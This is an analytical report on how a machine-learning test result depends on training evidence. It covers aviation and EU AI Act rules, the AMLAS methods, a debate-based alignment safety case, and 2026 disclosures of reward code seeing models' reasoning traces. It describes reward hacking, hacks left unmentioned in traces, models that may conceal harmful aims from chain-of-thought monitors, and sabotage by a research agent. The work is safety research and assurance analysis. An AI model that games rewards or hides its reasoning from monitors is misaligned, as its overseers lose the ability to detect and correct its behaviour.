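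| Flow simulation | The expected fall in error as cells shrink | The same calculation on a coarser grid | Grid convergence index |
| Clinical laboratories | Control material with an established range | One more sample on the same analyser | Limits around the control's usual value |

The repeats take little extra work, for different reasons. A control sample takes one more place on an analyser that is already running. In a three-dimensional simulation, doubling the width of the cells leaves only an eighth as many, so a coarse run needs a fraction of the computation of the fine one. MLPerf limits computation by stopping early in training, and still requires only three runs of its largest language models, so one lucky seed affects the result much more than it would with more runs.

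A pedestrian detector could meet all three conditions. Borg and colleagues built one small enough that a supplier could train it 20 times and publish the average and spread of the results. An assessor could then repeat the training a few times and check whether the new results fell within the expected range. However, the results would also fall within that range if every run had used the same leaked test images.

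For the most advanced language models, 20 full training runs would cost too much, and there is no standard curve for a model that has learned the right objective.

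## What do safety standards and laws for machine learning require?

MLPerf compares its entrants with a standard learning curve, but no such curve exists for a pedestrian detector, so regulators ask the developers for records of the training and then for a test. Three frameworks do this in some detail: guidance from the EU's aviation safety agency, a method from the University of York called AMLAS, and the EU's AI Act. None expressly voids a test result when the training evidence is missing, though each has a provision that comes close.

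### Aviation guidance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper lists numbered objectives for companies seeking approval for a system that assists people or works alongside them. EASA doesn't yet regard the paper as definitive guidance, but it can refer to the objectives in individual certification projects.

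| Objective | What the applicant should provide | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| LM-04 | A limit on how much worse the model could do in operation than in development | Upstream |
| LM-05 | Training curves for loss and error, and results on validation data | Upstream |
| LM-07 | Evidence that the training process is reproducible | Upstream |
| LM-11 | An analysis of the learning algorithm's stability | Upstream |
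| LM-09 | Performance on the test data | Downstream |
| LM-14 | A check of the LM-04 limit against the test data | Downstream |

Applicants should also decide before training what performance they expect on the training, validation and test data. As with Tan's mesh tolerance, this keeps them from picking a standard that the finished model happens to meet. But LM-05 sets no tolerance for convergence, so its wording would allow a curve that is still falling if the applicant documents it.

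For LM-07, applicants should choose a type of model that is complex enough to learn the task but not so complex that small changes in the training data produce a very different model. They can check this by training on different samples of the data. LM-11 covers other disturbances, such as wrong labels, added noise and different random starting weights. The applicant chooses how to measure stability, which can decide the result. For example, the 50 image classifiers of D'Amour and colleagues would look very stable on the ordinary test photographs but much less so on the pixelated ones.

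LM-04 is the most mathematical objective. EASA gives an example of a limit that applicants could calculate from the training data. Let *N* be the number of training examples and *d* the VC dimension, which measures how many different patterns a type of model can fit. Let δ be the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. The gap between the error in training and the error in operation is then less than

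√((*d* × ln(2*N*/*d*) + ln(1/δ)) / *N*)

Suppose *d* is 7.5 million, the number of weights in the detector that Borg and colleagues built, though the true value is probably higher. With 10 million training images and δ = 5%, the formula allows a gap of 86 percentage points, which is too large to be useful. Reducing the gap to five points would take about 27 billion images. EASA acknowledges that these limits are often too loose for neural networks unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of data.

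EASA's alternative is to calculate the limit from a large test set. With 10,000 test images, a standard formula shows that the measured error will be within 1.4 percentage points of the true error with 95% probability, however many weights the model has. This works only if the images are a random sample of those the model will process in operation and were not used to train or choose the model. The practical way to meet LM-04 therefore depends on more upstream evidence, a record that the test images were kept separate.

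### When a test set wears out

For safety-related systems, EASA asks that the test data share no examples with the training or validation data. If the model does badly on the test, the developers may improve the data or change the training settings. EASA warns that this "may invalidate the test data set", in which case the applicant needs a new, independent one.

This can happen even if no test image enters the training data. Suppose a detector must find 93% of the 1,000 pedestrians in a test, and every version the developers build would find 92% on the road. Each version has about a 13% chance of passing by luck. If the developers test 20 versions and the versions' mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 94%. Real versions share many of their mistakes, which lowers this figure, but developers who study the images the detector got wrong can fix those cases without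 improving the detector much elsewhere.

EASA's warning is the closest the concept paper comes to a dependency rule, because whether a later score counts depends on what the developers did after an earlier one. The first version's failure is still a fair result. However, the warning is in the explanatory text, not in a numbered objective, and EASA gives no criterion for when a test set has become invalid.

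The concept paper has no similar warning about missing training curves. An applicant without them does not meet LM-05, but the paper does not change the status of the LM-09 test result. This difference makes sense, because stopping training early doesn't make a test result unreliable the way leaked test data does.

EASA also won't currently accept systems that continue learning in operation. Each update to such a system would make earlier test results less informative, because they describe the weights as they were when tested.

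### The 2025 proposal

On 10 November 2025 EASA published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, the first step towards turning such guidance into regulation. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal keeps the concept paper's focus on systems that assist people or work with them, and covers supervised and unsupervised learning (in which the training examples have no labels). It differs from the concept paper mainly in legal form. EASA describes it as detailed specifications that respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

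According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the consultation was to last three months, and a second proposal was planned for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal and didn't list the second proposal among its recent work.

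According to the same conference paper, training evidence is needed because a model's behaviour can't be separated from the data and learning process behind it. The paper also includes an exception for software tools, which may not need EASA's qualification process if someone fully and independently checks their outputs, but do need it if people rely on the outputs without such a check. The exception could cover the museum, whose staff check every photograph, but not a car that brakes in response to the detector's output.

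The 2024 concept paper did not cover reinforcement learning. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue that adds it, along with systems that operate with little or no human involvement. EASA took comments until 12 August.

### AMLAS

AMLAS divides the development of a machine learning component into six stages. Each stage ends with a template for part of the safety case. The templates, which Hawkins and colleagues supply as guidance, have no legal force. The most relevant stages here are data management, model learning and verification.

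*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a program that detects stop signs for a self-driving car. The program must detect a stop sign in 95% of video frames when the sign is within 80 metres. The paper translates this and two other safety requirements into a minimum score of 0.90 on a standard measure of object detection. The program must maintain that score across different levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. The levels listed in the paper make 1,728 combinations.

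The safety case then needs three arguments:

- **Data:** The developers specified the right data, and the data they collected meet the specification. This covers the data for development, internal testing and verification.
- **Model learning:** The model passes the internal test, and the developers chose a suitable type of model, settings and process. Their development log is the evidence for these choices.
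- **Verification:** The model meets each safety requirement in independent tests, formal proofs or both. A verification log shows that the verification work was independent of development.

How much an upstream gap weakens the verification claim depends on where the gap is. If the data specification leaves out damaged signs, the developers won't train on them, and the verification team might not test on them either, because its data have to meet the same specification. Two of the three damage levels would be missing, so the test would cover only 576 of the 1,728 combinations. The program could get an excellent score and still miss every bent or faded stop sign.

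If only the training images lack damaged signs, the problem is much less serious for the test. The program may do badly on damaged signs, but the verification images include them, so a low score won't be misleading.

The effect of a missing log also depends on which log it is. If the verification log is missing, nobody can show that the developers never saw the verification images, which directly weakens the test result. A missing development log removes the evidence for claims about the type of model and the training process, but the results of an independent test remain mostly credible.

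The structure of the safety case suggests that some of this evidence must be sound before the rest can be interpreted. The central claim, that the model meets its safety requirements, refers to a particular model and particular data. Paterson and colleagues attach the learning argument to the model and the data argument to the data at "assurance claim points", where the writer has to justify confidence in part of the argument. They add that the arguments in a safety case "only hold when these contexts also hold". Taken literally, this means that the verification claim doesn't hold if the data argument fails. But AMLAS has no instruction to disregard the test score in that case, so assessors would have to draw that conclusion themselves.

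If verification reveals a problem, AMLAS requires developers to return to an earlier stage. Hawkins and colleagues insist on hiding the verification data from developers, who could otherwise train a model to avoid specific failures without fixing the general weakness behind them. Yet developers learn something from every failed verification, even if they never see the data. EASA's warning about overused test sets therefore applies to AMLAS too.

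### Reinforcement learning

A model that learns by reinforcement creates much of its own data by acting, so developers can't collect a complete dataset beforehand. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to this case and calls the result AMLAS-RL. It replaces the three datasets with a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan that the developers don't get to see. The training plan covers the simulator, how each attempt ends and how the team will track learning. The development log must include the reward function.

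Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, running out of energy or spending too long in unsafe zones. The team planned to train it for 500 attempts and record the reward, successes, collisions and time in unsafe zones. They would use the resulting curves to decide whether the model was ready for testing, needed more training or had to be rebuilt.

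This puts a check on convergence before the test, but with no numerical tolerance. One of the curves was also a poor guide to convergence, because it showed the cumulative number of successes. That number keeps rising as long as the vehicle ever succeeds, even if its success rate stopped improving long ago. The team saw that the vehicle had learned a way of reaching the goal and moved on to testing:

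| Measure | Requirement | Internal test (1,000 trials) | General verification (500 trials) | Starting near the obstacle (250 trials) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal with energy left | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | At most 20 steps | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 |

The vehicle passed the general tests but missed two requirements when it started close to the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues therefore recommend revising all three plans. Random starting positions had hidden the problem, which shows the value of a verification team that looks for weak points.

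The results in the table are weaker evidence than they appear, though. With 1,000 trials, the standard error of the success rate is about 1.5 percentage points, so a result of 60.2% doesn't establish that the true rate is at least 60%. With 250 trials, the standard error is about three points, so the 57.6% result could be below 60% by chance. The safety requirement also limits the time in unsafe zones on each mission, so an average below 20 steps doesn't show that the vehicle met it.

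AMLAS-RL's other main addition concerns reward hacking. The vehicle earned reward for getting closer to the goal and lost 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. This formula doesn't penalize driving the whole way in reverse, which could be dangerous depending on how the vehicle carries the goods. A vehicle that did this could still have a perfect reward curve. Imrie and colleagues therefore treat the reward as evidence of whether the model is learning and has converged, but not of whether it behaves safely. They recommend verification tests that use measures other than the reward to expose reward hacking.

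AMLAS-RL stops the process if no model meets the safety requirements in the internal test. It has no equivalent rule for a model that passes the test even though its training never converged. In practice, the team checks convergence at a fixed point in the process and uses its own judgement to decide whether to continue.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is binding law and has the most severe consequence for bad training data. It classes certain uses of AI as high-risk and requires the training, validation and test data for those systems to meet quality standards, such as being relevant and sufficiently representative. For some of these systems, a notified body (an outside assessor approved by a national authority) must check compliance before the provider can sell them.

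The European Commission's *Annex VII* page reproduces the procedure, in which the notified body first examines the technical documentation. It can get full access to the training, validation and test data where relevant and necessary, and can demand more evidence or more tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, the notified body must run adequate tests itself. It can get access to the model, including its weights, only if all other reasonable ways of checking compliance have proved insufficient.

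Under Annex VII, access to the training data comes first and access to the weights is a last resort. This is nearly the reverse of how outsiders usually examine a leading language model, since they can normally question the model but rarely see its training data.

If the system doesn't comply, the notified body must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. If the fault is in the training data, the provider must also retrain the system before applying again. Suppose a program finds 97% of tumours in a hospital's scans, but its developers trained it only on images from one type of scanner. If the notified body decides that the data aren't representative enough, the company must retrain the program before reapplying, even if the program does well in a new test on images from other scanners.

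In this respect the Act is stricter than a dependency rule, under which new evidence could restore a void score. The notified body can refuse because of the training data alone, without deciding whether the 97% is accurate. The score also loses most of its use once the company retrains, because the new model has different weights and needs its own test.

The retraining clause covers data that fail the requirement, and Annex VII has no separate provision for data that nobody can trace. If the company had failed to submit records it still had, it could presumably add them to a new application without retraining. If the records no longer exist, it might be unable to show that the data were adequate, and retraining could be the only option. The clause doesn't mention the training objective or convergence, but faults in those could still lead to a refusal if they made the system break another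 requirement, such as the one on accuracy.

### Who has to use this procedure, and when

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems because standards and national authorities weren't ready. It took effect on 27 July 2026, days before many of the requirements were due to apply.

| Type of system | Role of Annex VII | Requirements apply from |
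|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | Full procedure, unless the provider may assess itself | 2 December 2027 |
| Most other high-risk uses, such as hiring | None, because the provider assesses itself | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products such as medical devices and lifts | Data access, testing and retraining provisions, within the product's usual approval procedure | 2 August 2028 |
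| AI in aircraft, cars and machinery | None, because separate laws apply | Set by those laws |

Not every system has to go through the Annex VII procedure. Providers of biometric systems can assess themselves if they have fully applied the official European standards. Some product manufacturers can also avoid an outside assessment if their product's law allows it and they have applied standards that cover the AI requirements. The tumour program would normally fall under the rules for medical devices. The pedestrian detector falls under vehicle law, so it wouldn't go through Annex VII.

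Systems on the market before these dates don't have to comply until their design changes significantly, though systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A poorly trained system could therefore stay on sale for years without anyone being able to invoke the retraining clause.

A general-purpose language model doesn't need an Annex VII certificate by itself. A company that builds a high-risk biometric system on such a model might need one for that system, and the notified body could then ask about the training data of both the system and the model.

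### Requiring everything, or making one thing a condition

All three frameworks mostly use joint requirements. An applicant who lacks the training evidence is refused, as under a dependency rule, but the two approaches lead to different results when an assessor excuses the missing evidence.

EASA, for instance, adjusts its objectives to the risk of the application. Suppose an assessor excuses the applicant for a low-risk system from showing that the test data stayed separate from the training data. Under a joint requirement, the test result would still count in full. Under a dependency rule, it would count only if the assessor had some other reason to believe that the model hadn't seen the test data.

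In the earlier example with invented probabilities, an assessor who waived the training evidence and then read a pass as if training had been sound would put the chance that the detector is adequate at 0.905 instead of 0.736. (Whether other evidence could make up for the gap is a separate question.)

However, it would be a mistake to make a score's validity depend on every upstream item. Of the evidence that EASA requests, the separation of the test data is a good candidate for a condition because it determines what the score measures. If the training curve were also a condition, losing it would void the score of a detector that had passed a fresh and independent test.

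## How would a safety case for an advanced model depend on training evidence?

An independent test can largely make up for a lost training curve if somebody knows the right answers to the test questions. When an AI system does work that people can't easily check, there may be nobody who does. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a safety case for such a system. Its authors work at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, and describe their sketch as the first whose central evidence is theory about training instead of test results.

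The system is an AI agent, slightly more capable than people, that does AI research inside the company that built it. Developers send it a question, and it works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection. It then returns something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre. Buhl and colleagues focus mostly on the danger of sabotage, such as faked results. The safety case is hypothetical, and they don't think anyone could make it convincingly with current techniques.

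The company would train the agent through debate. One model answers a question and defends the answer, a second looks for flaws, and a judge picks the winner. Training rewards the winner. The judge doesn't need to be able to answer the original question, because the debaters narrow the dispute to a small point. In an example from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), an argument about a large change to a program comes down to which version of a library the company uses. Honesty is meant to be the best strategy, because a false answer contains a flaw the opponent can expose.

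### Four claims

Buhl and colleagues rest the case on four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game. Neither debater could do much better with any other policy, meaning its way of playing across all debates.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small, stated fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays within a set limit while the agent is in use, because debate training continues.
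4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm at that error rate.

The second claim is that *if* a model is in equilibrium, it makes few mistakes. This is a claim about the game, so a mathematician could prove it before anyone had trained a model. Without the first claim, the proof is still valid, but we can't use it to infer how often this particular agent is wrong. The argument's logic already includes this dependency, so nobody has to add a rule for it.

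The later claims depend on the error rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run and that sabotage requires at least 30 bad actions. The agent would average 10 bad actions per run at an error rate of 1% and 50 at 5%. If the first claim fails, the developers don't know which error rate to use.

Even if the average is correct, the mistakes could cluster in some runs. Up to a third of the runs could contain 30 mistakes each while the average stayed at 10. Buhl and colleagues assume that every mistake does as much harm as possible, and they rely on the resets to stop mistakes from accumulating across runs. A finished case would also have to limit how many mistakes could cluster in a single run.

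### Has training reached equilibrium?

The first claim has three parts: that an efficient pair of models in equilibrium exists, that training has converged to a local equilibrium, and that this local equilibrium is close to a global one.

Only a proof could establish the first part. The sketch uses prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues published soon afterwards. The prover breaks its answer into subclaims, and the estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then challenges one of these probabilities, and the two repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach a question that a human can judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a good enough estimator exists and put an upper limit on the computation it needs. One factor in that limit grows eightfold with each extra subclaim, so with nine subclaims it is about 134 million. An estimator may need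 far less computation than the limit, and UK AISI lists reducing the amount needed as an open problem.

In a local equilibrium, neither debater can do better by slightly changing its policy. As evidence that training has reached one, Buhl and colleagues propose that the returns from further training are diminishing and that the outputs look at least roughly reasonable. Diminishing returns are weak evidence in debate, as in other training where models play against each other.

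*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a better check. A team at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model to act as both a solver of maths problems and a critic, then matched each solver and critic against opponents from slightly earlier and later in training. For roughly the first 40% of the run, later solvers did better against the same critic. After that, neither side improved consistently, and the team saw no clear cycling. But the check compares only policies that training produced, so it can't rule out a much better one that training never found.

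Suppose the critic checks only an answer's calculations, and the solver learns to put its errors in the assumptions. Slightly better arithmetic won't help the critic, so its reward levels off. It would win far more often if it examined the assumptions, but that requires a large change in its strategy. The debaters are in a local equilibrium far from a global one.

The maths experiment may contain a real case. The solver's accuracy levelled off at about 74.7%, while the same model reached 77.3% when trained on the known answers. The critic's reward also stopped rising fairly early, although a critic trained on known answers learned to recognise wrong solutions. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge, a weaker AI model, was too noisy or too stubborn for the critic to persuade. If so, the debaters may have been close to equilibrium in a badly judged game, and the second claim is the one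 that fails.

Buhl and colleagues have little evidence for the third part. They point out that a computer can quickly solve games small enough to write out as a table, but debate is too large for that. They have no good evidence that training won't get stuck. Their main worry is exploration. A familiar risk in reinforcement learning is that rewards level off because the model never tries a better strategy. Nobody yet knows how to show that a model has explored enough, which they call a "major gap".

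Later theory supports the concern. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) points out that debaters may be unable to find a winning honest strategy even when one exists. It constructs problems that competing debaters can never learn, although cooperating debaters would learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. Proving the first part of the claim therefore does little to establish the third.

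### How close is close enough?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a formula for how near the debaters must be to equilibrium. Let *d* be the number of times the debaters break a claim into subclaims, and let ρ measure how sensitive each claim is to errors in its subclaims. If neither debater could gain as much as

ε / ρ^(*d* + 1)

by changing its policy, then under the theorem's other assumptions the prover is wrong less than 5ε of the time. (The prover's possible gain takes into account how the estimator would respond.)

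With ρ = 4, *d* = 3 and ε = 1%, the error rate is below 5% if the possible gain is below 0.01/256, or about 0.00004, on a scale from −1 to 1. If the payoff from a single debate has a standard deviation of 0.1, the developers would need about 6.6 million debates just to reduce the standard error to that size. A reward curve that looks flat on a chart is far too imprecise to show that the possible gain is this small.

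Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers can use the prover's average payoff to tell whether training succeeded. In this example, an honest prover earns at least 1/256, or about 0.0039. The theorem guarantees that some estimator can hold a frequently wrong prover below that amount, but the estimator the developers trained may be too weak to do so. The payoff is therefore another downstream score that is good evidence only if the developers have already shown that the estimator is well trained.

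### What each failure removes

The second claim can fail even if training is perfect. For instance, an argument can be obfuscated, meaning that it contains a flaw neither debater can find. Suppose a prover claims that a huge number is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ranges and asserts that no range contains a factor. A quick test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, but finding a factor could take far too long. If the critic has to name a range that contains a factor, the prover can give a false answer without being refuted. Prover-estimator debate addresses this by letting the estimator express doubt about every range without locating the flaw.

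The judge can also be wrong in predictable ways. In early trials by Kenton and colleagues, the judge favoured long criticisms, so the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, and the researchers had to impose a word limit.

| What fails | What the argument loses | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| No efficient models are in equilibrium | A state that training could reach | A theorem about models that nobody can build |
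| Training hasn't converged, or has settled far from the global equilibrium | The error bound for this agent | A theorem that might apply to another agent |
| Equilibrium doesn't lead to few mistakes | The link between winning and being right | An agent that is good at winning debates |
| The error rate drifts during use | The bound after deployment | A bound for the conditions of training |
| The deployment can't tolerate the error rate | The conclusion that this use is safe | An error rate that might be acceptable elsewhere |

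The failure in the third row also changes what the training evidence means. If winning depends on misleading the judge, proof that training reached equilibrium shows that the agent has become very good at misleading people. Buhl and colleagues note that evidence of thorough exploration is much more useful when developers trust the reward. The first claim is therefore reassuring only if the second is true, and the second applies to this agent only if the first is true.

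Proofs can also contain errors. An early version of the theorem by Brown-Cohen and colleagues used an incorrect definition of stability, the condition that small errors in the subclaims have only small effects on the conclusion. Three of them found and corrected the mistake. Until then, a safety case that cited the early version would have lacked support for the second claim, even with flawless training records.

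### Could accuracy tests replace the training claim?

A simpler approach would be to measure the error rate directly. If the agent answered 300 randomly chosen questions without a mistake, the developers could be 95% confident that its error rate on such questions was below about 1%, regardless of how they had trained it. The first two claims would then be unnecessary.

Buhl and colleagues reject this because developers can't directly verify whether the agent's answers are true, which is the reason for using debate. They expect a typical task to take a person 5 to 15 days. At 10 days each, redoing 300 tasks would take 3,000 working days, or about 13 years of one person's time. A large AI company could afford that. The harder problem is that the human answers may also be wrong. If experts make mistakes on 5% of the tasks, comparing the agent's answers with theirs can't establish an error rate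 of 1% unless the company has a reliable way to settle disagreements.

The developers could test the agent only on questions with known answers, such as maths problems, but these aren't a random sample of the agent's work. Buhl and colleagues want the case to cover an agent that deliberately causes harm where the judges can't detect it. Such an agent could get full marks on every question that people can check.

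Tests still help with other parts of the argument. In maths, developers can hold trial debates and compare the judges' verdicts with the known answers. In other fields, they can at least look for known biases.

Tests can also show that something has gone wrong. Kenton and colleagues trained one version of their solver without a critic, so it only had to convince the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, which the team could see only because they knew the right answers. A poor result on checkable questions would therefore be strong evidence against the safety case, while a good result mainly supports it for questions of that kind. In its research agenda, UK AISI's alignment team aims to combine theoretical guarantees with tests of behaviour and studies of models' internals, and to find better ways of showing convergence.

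### Checking answers without relying on the prover's training

A newer protocol could make the case less dependent on the first claim. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), the prover again breaks a claim into subclaims and says which are true. The second debater calculates how sensitive the claim is to errors in the subclaims. If it is too sensitive, the prover loses at once. Otherwise, the second debater picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

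Suppose a claim is true if most of the relevant studies support it, and the prover says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, the prover must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the studies as supportive. A study picked at random from those the prover called supportive then has at least a 1 in 4 chance of being misdescribed. If the prover instead says that 50 of 99 studies support the claim, a single error could overturn it, so the protocol rejects the argument. It would also reject the argument about the prime number, because one bad range is enough to make the conclusion false.

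With a chance of 1 in 4 at each of three levels, a wrong answer loses at least 1 debate in 64, whatever strategy the prover uses. About 190 debates would expose it with 95% probability. The second debater follows a fixed procedure and doesn't need to know which subclaims are false. The prover's training therefore no longer matters for catching wrong answers, but it still determines how often the agent can find and defend a correct one.

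The tradeoff is that the protocol rejects some correct arguments, such as long proofs in which every step matters. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better on the same kind of argument if it can only ask for human judgements and can't examine how people reach them.

The guarantee also assumes that the human judge's final verdict is correct. If judges wrongly rejected just 1% of true subclaims, independently each time, a correct answer would lose at least one of 190 debates about 85% of the time. A rule that allowed some losses would need many more debates to distinguish honest provers from dishonest ones.

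Experiments suggest that judges are much less reliable than this, at least when they judge whole debates instead of the narrow final questions in these protocols. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two statements about unfamiliar science and technology, so guessing would have given 50% accuracy. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that changes in presentation shifted human verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the altered side, whether or not that side was right.

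The sketch by Buhl and colleagues uses an AI model to imitate human judges, which adds another source of error. Carro and colleagues also tested AI judges weaker than the debaters. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be due to chance.

Buhl and colleagues expect random judging errors to average out during training and worry mainly about systematic ones. Lechner and colleagues show that, for some problems, the debaters' mistakes can outnumber the wrong verdicts by an arbitrarily large factor. Their result allows the wrong verdicts to fall in the worst possible places, so it doesn't show that random errors would do the same damage. But it does mean that a low rate of judging errors doesn't guarantee a low error rate in the trained agent.

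## What happens when a training fault is found after the tests are done?

The debate safety case is hypothetical, but in 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each disclosed a real training fault that could weaken evidence about a model. In all three cases, the program that scores a model during training had access to the model's reasoning traces, the text the model writes to work through a problem before answering.

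Developers read a model's reasoning traces to learn what it is trying to do. Suppose a coding model can't solve a task and writes in its trace that it will make the program exit before the tests run. A monitor, usually another AI model, can flag that sentence. But if training penalises such sentences, the model can earn more reward either by giving up the trick or by no longer mentioning it, and the traces look better in both cases. Clean traces are therefore good evidence about the model's behaviour only if there is also evidence that training neither rewarded nor punished what the traces said.

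The fault weakens reassuring results more than alarming ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a harmful aim has a 90% chance of showing up in the traces an assessor reads, and that a harmless model has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. Clean traces are then 9.5 times as likely from a harmless model as from a harmful one (0.95/0.10). If training has taught the model to conceal a harmful aim, so that it shows up only 30% of the time, the ratio drops to 1.4 (0.95/0.70). An alarm is 18 times as likely from a harmful model without the fault (0.90/0.05) and still 6 times as likely with it (0.30/0.05). An assessor who learns of the fault should find clean traces much less reassuring but still take alarming ones seriously.

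### Three disclosures

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) came out in April and covers Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company had released only to selected customers. OpenAI later published a post about its own fault. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, read an early draft and responded with *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. (CoT means chain of thought, another name for a reasoning trace, and RL means reinforcement learning.)

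In October, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally reached the traces. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which is quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | A technical error let reward code see traces | AI graders could see traces | A penalty for shortcuts also applied to traces |
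| Extent | About 8% of training episodes for Mythos Preview; also Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | Several released models; at most 1.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking | One small run, not part of any released model |
| Discovery | During the development of Mythos Preview | A new automated scan of past runs | Analysis of an existing run |
| Effect on traces | Unknown | No clear loss measured | More shortcuts taken without mention |

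Anthropic's error occurred in three kinds of task: operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and maths problems. Exposure alone needn't have done any harm. A program that checks only whether a spreadsheet contains the right total gives the same reward whatever is in the trace. But Anthropic reports that in some cases the traces also went to preference models, which score answers by how much people would like them, and that this would have put some pressure on the traces.

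### A measure that improved because of the fault

Under such pressure in Google's run, references to reward hacking in the traces became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

An assessor who counted suspicious words in the traces would have concluded that the training was working, because the fault improved this downstream measure even as the behaviour it was supposed to measure got worse. If the model hacked 1,000 tasks at the start and hacks rose by the same 26% as the suspicious features, it would have hacked 1,260 tasks at the end, and unmentioned hacks would have risen from 112 to about 459.

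Under this example's assumptions, openly mentioned hacks fell only from 888 to about 801, or 10%, so the 61% doesn't measure that fall. The model may have used fewer suspicious words in each trace while still openly mentioning most of its hacks.

To check that the penalty was responsible, Google looked at a comparable run in which the reward was computed without the traces. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run. This is good evidence about the cause, although it comes from small runs and doesn't show how quickly a large model would change. Dragan and Popa use the case to explain why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its traces.

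A developer can also discover late that traces should be trusted less, even if training had no known fault. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, is better at controlling what it writes in its traces than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark for this ability didn't exist yet.

### Finding the fault sooner

A developer can detect exposed traces by inspecting what the reward program receives, without knowing whether the model has changed. If 8% of episodes expose the trace, a random sample of 100 episodes would miss the problem about once in 4,000 attempts. Finding an error that affects 1.5% of episodes with 95% probability takes about 200 samples, and finding one that affects 0.01% takes about 30,000, which is too many to check by hand.

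An automated scan can cover far more. It can also test whether exposure matters by changing only the trace in an episode and recomputing the reward. If the reward changes by more than its usual random variation, the trace affected it. The developer can run the scan before training, or afterwards if it has kept the reward program and the episodes. OpenAI found the fault with the scanner it built, but only after the runs had finished and people were using the models.

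Anthropic's error lasted through at least three models. A separate error had also exposed far fewer traces near the end of Opus 4.6's training. Redwood Research repeats its staff's earlier warning that Anthropic's safety assessments will become untrustworthy if the company can't be confident that development is going to plan. The staff added that similar mistakes could be fatal with riskier models, and that mistakes will become more likely as developers hand more of the work to AI. They also praised Anthropic for reporting the errors.

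Anthropic's report concludes that the errors found during the development of Mythos Preview don't pose significant safety risks at that model's level of ability, but that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. This is more reassuring about Mythos Preview than about the company's procedures, because the next model goes through those procedures too.

### What OpenAI tested

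OpenAI investigated whether the fault had made its models less monitorable. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, define monitorability as how accurately a monitor can predict a particular property of a model's actions, such as whether the model cheated. Their score is

share of cases with the property that the monitor catches × share of cases without it that the monitor clears

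A monitor that catches 90% of cheating and clears 95% of honest work scores 0.855. One that flips a coin scores 0.25, and one that calls everything cheating scores zero.

The score is still useful after a fault in the traces because some tests don't rely on the traces for the right answer. In one test, the model gets a coding task that nobody can complete honestly. If its code passes the checks, it must have cheated, regardless of what it wrote in its trace. A monitor then reads the trace and tries to tell whether the model cheated.

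A fault as large as the one in Google's run would show up clearly in the score. If a monitor caught every hack the model mentioned, missed all the others and raised no false alarms, the score would fall from 0.888 to 0.636. Guan and colleagues also deliberately put pressure on models' traces during training, and their tests detected the damage.

OpenAI found that the score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. It also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant, and the score was again unaffected. It didn't retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking. In a separate check, OpenAI found that access to the traces had no easily measured effect on its graders' scores.

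### What those tests could miss

Redwood Research estimates that this evidence removed about 80% of the worry the fault had added about releasing these models. It sees a roughly 3% chance that the training made them suppress mentions of power-seeking aims or had a similarly concerning effect.

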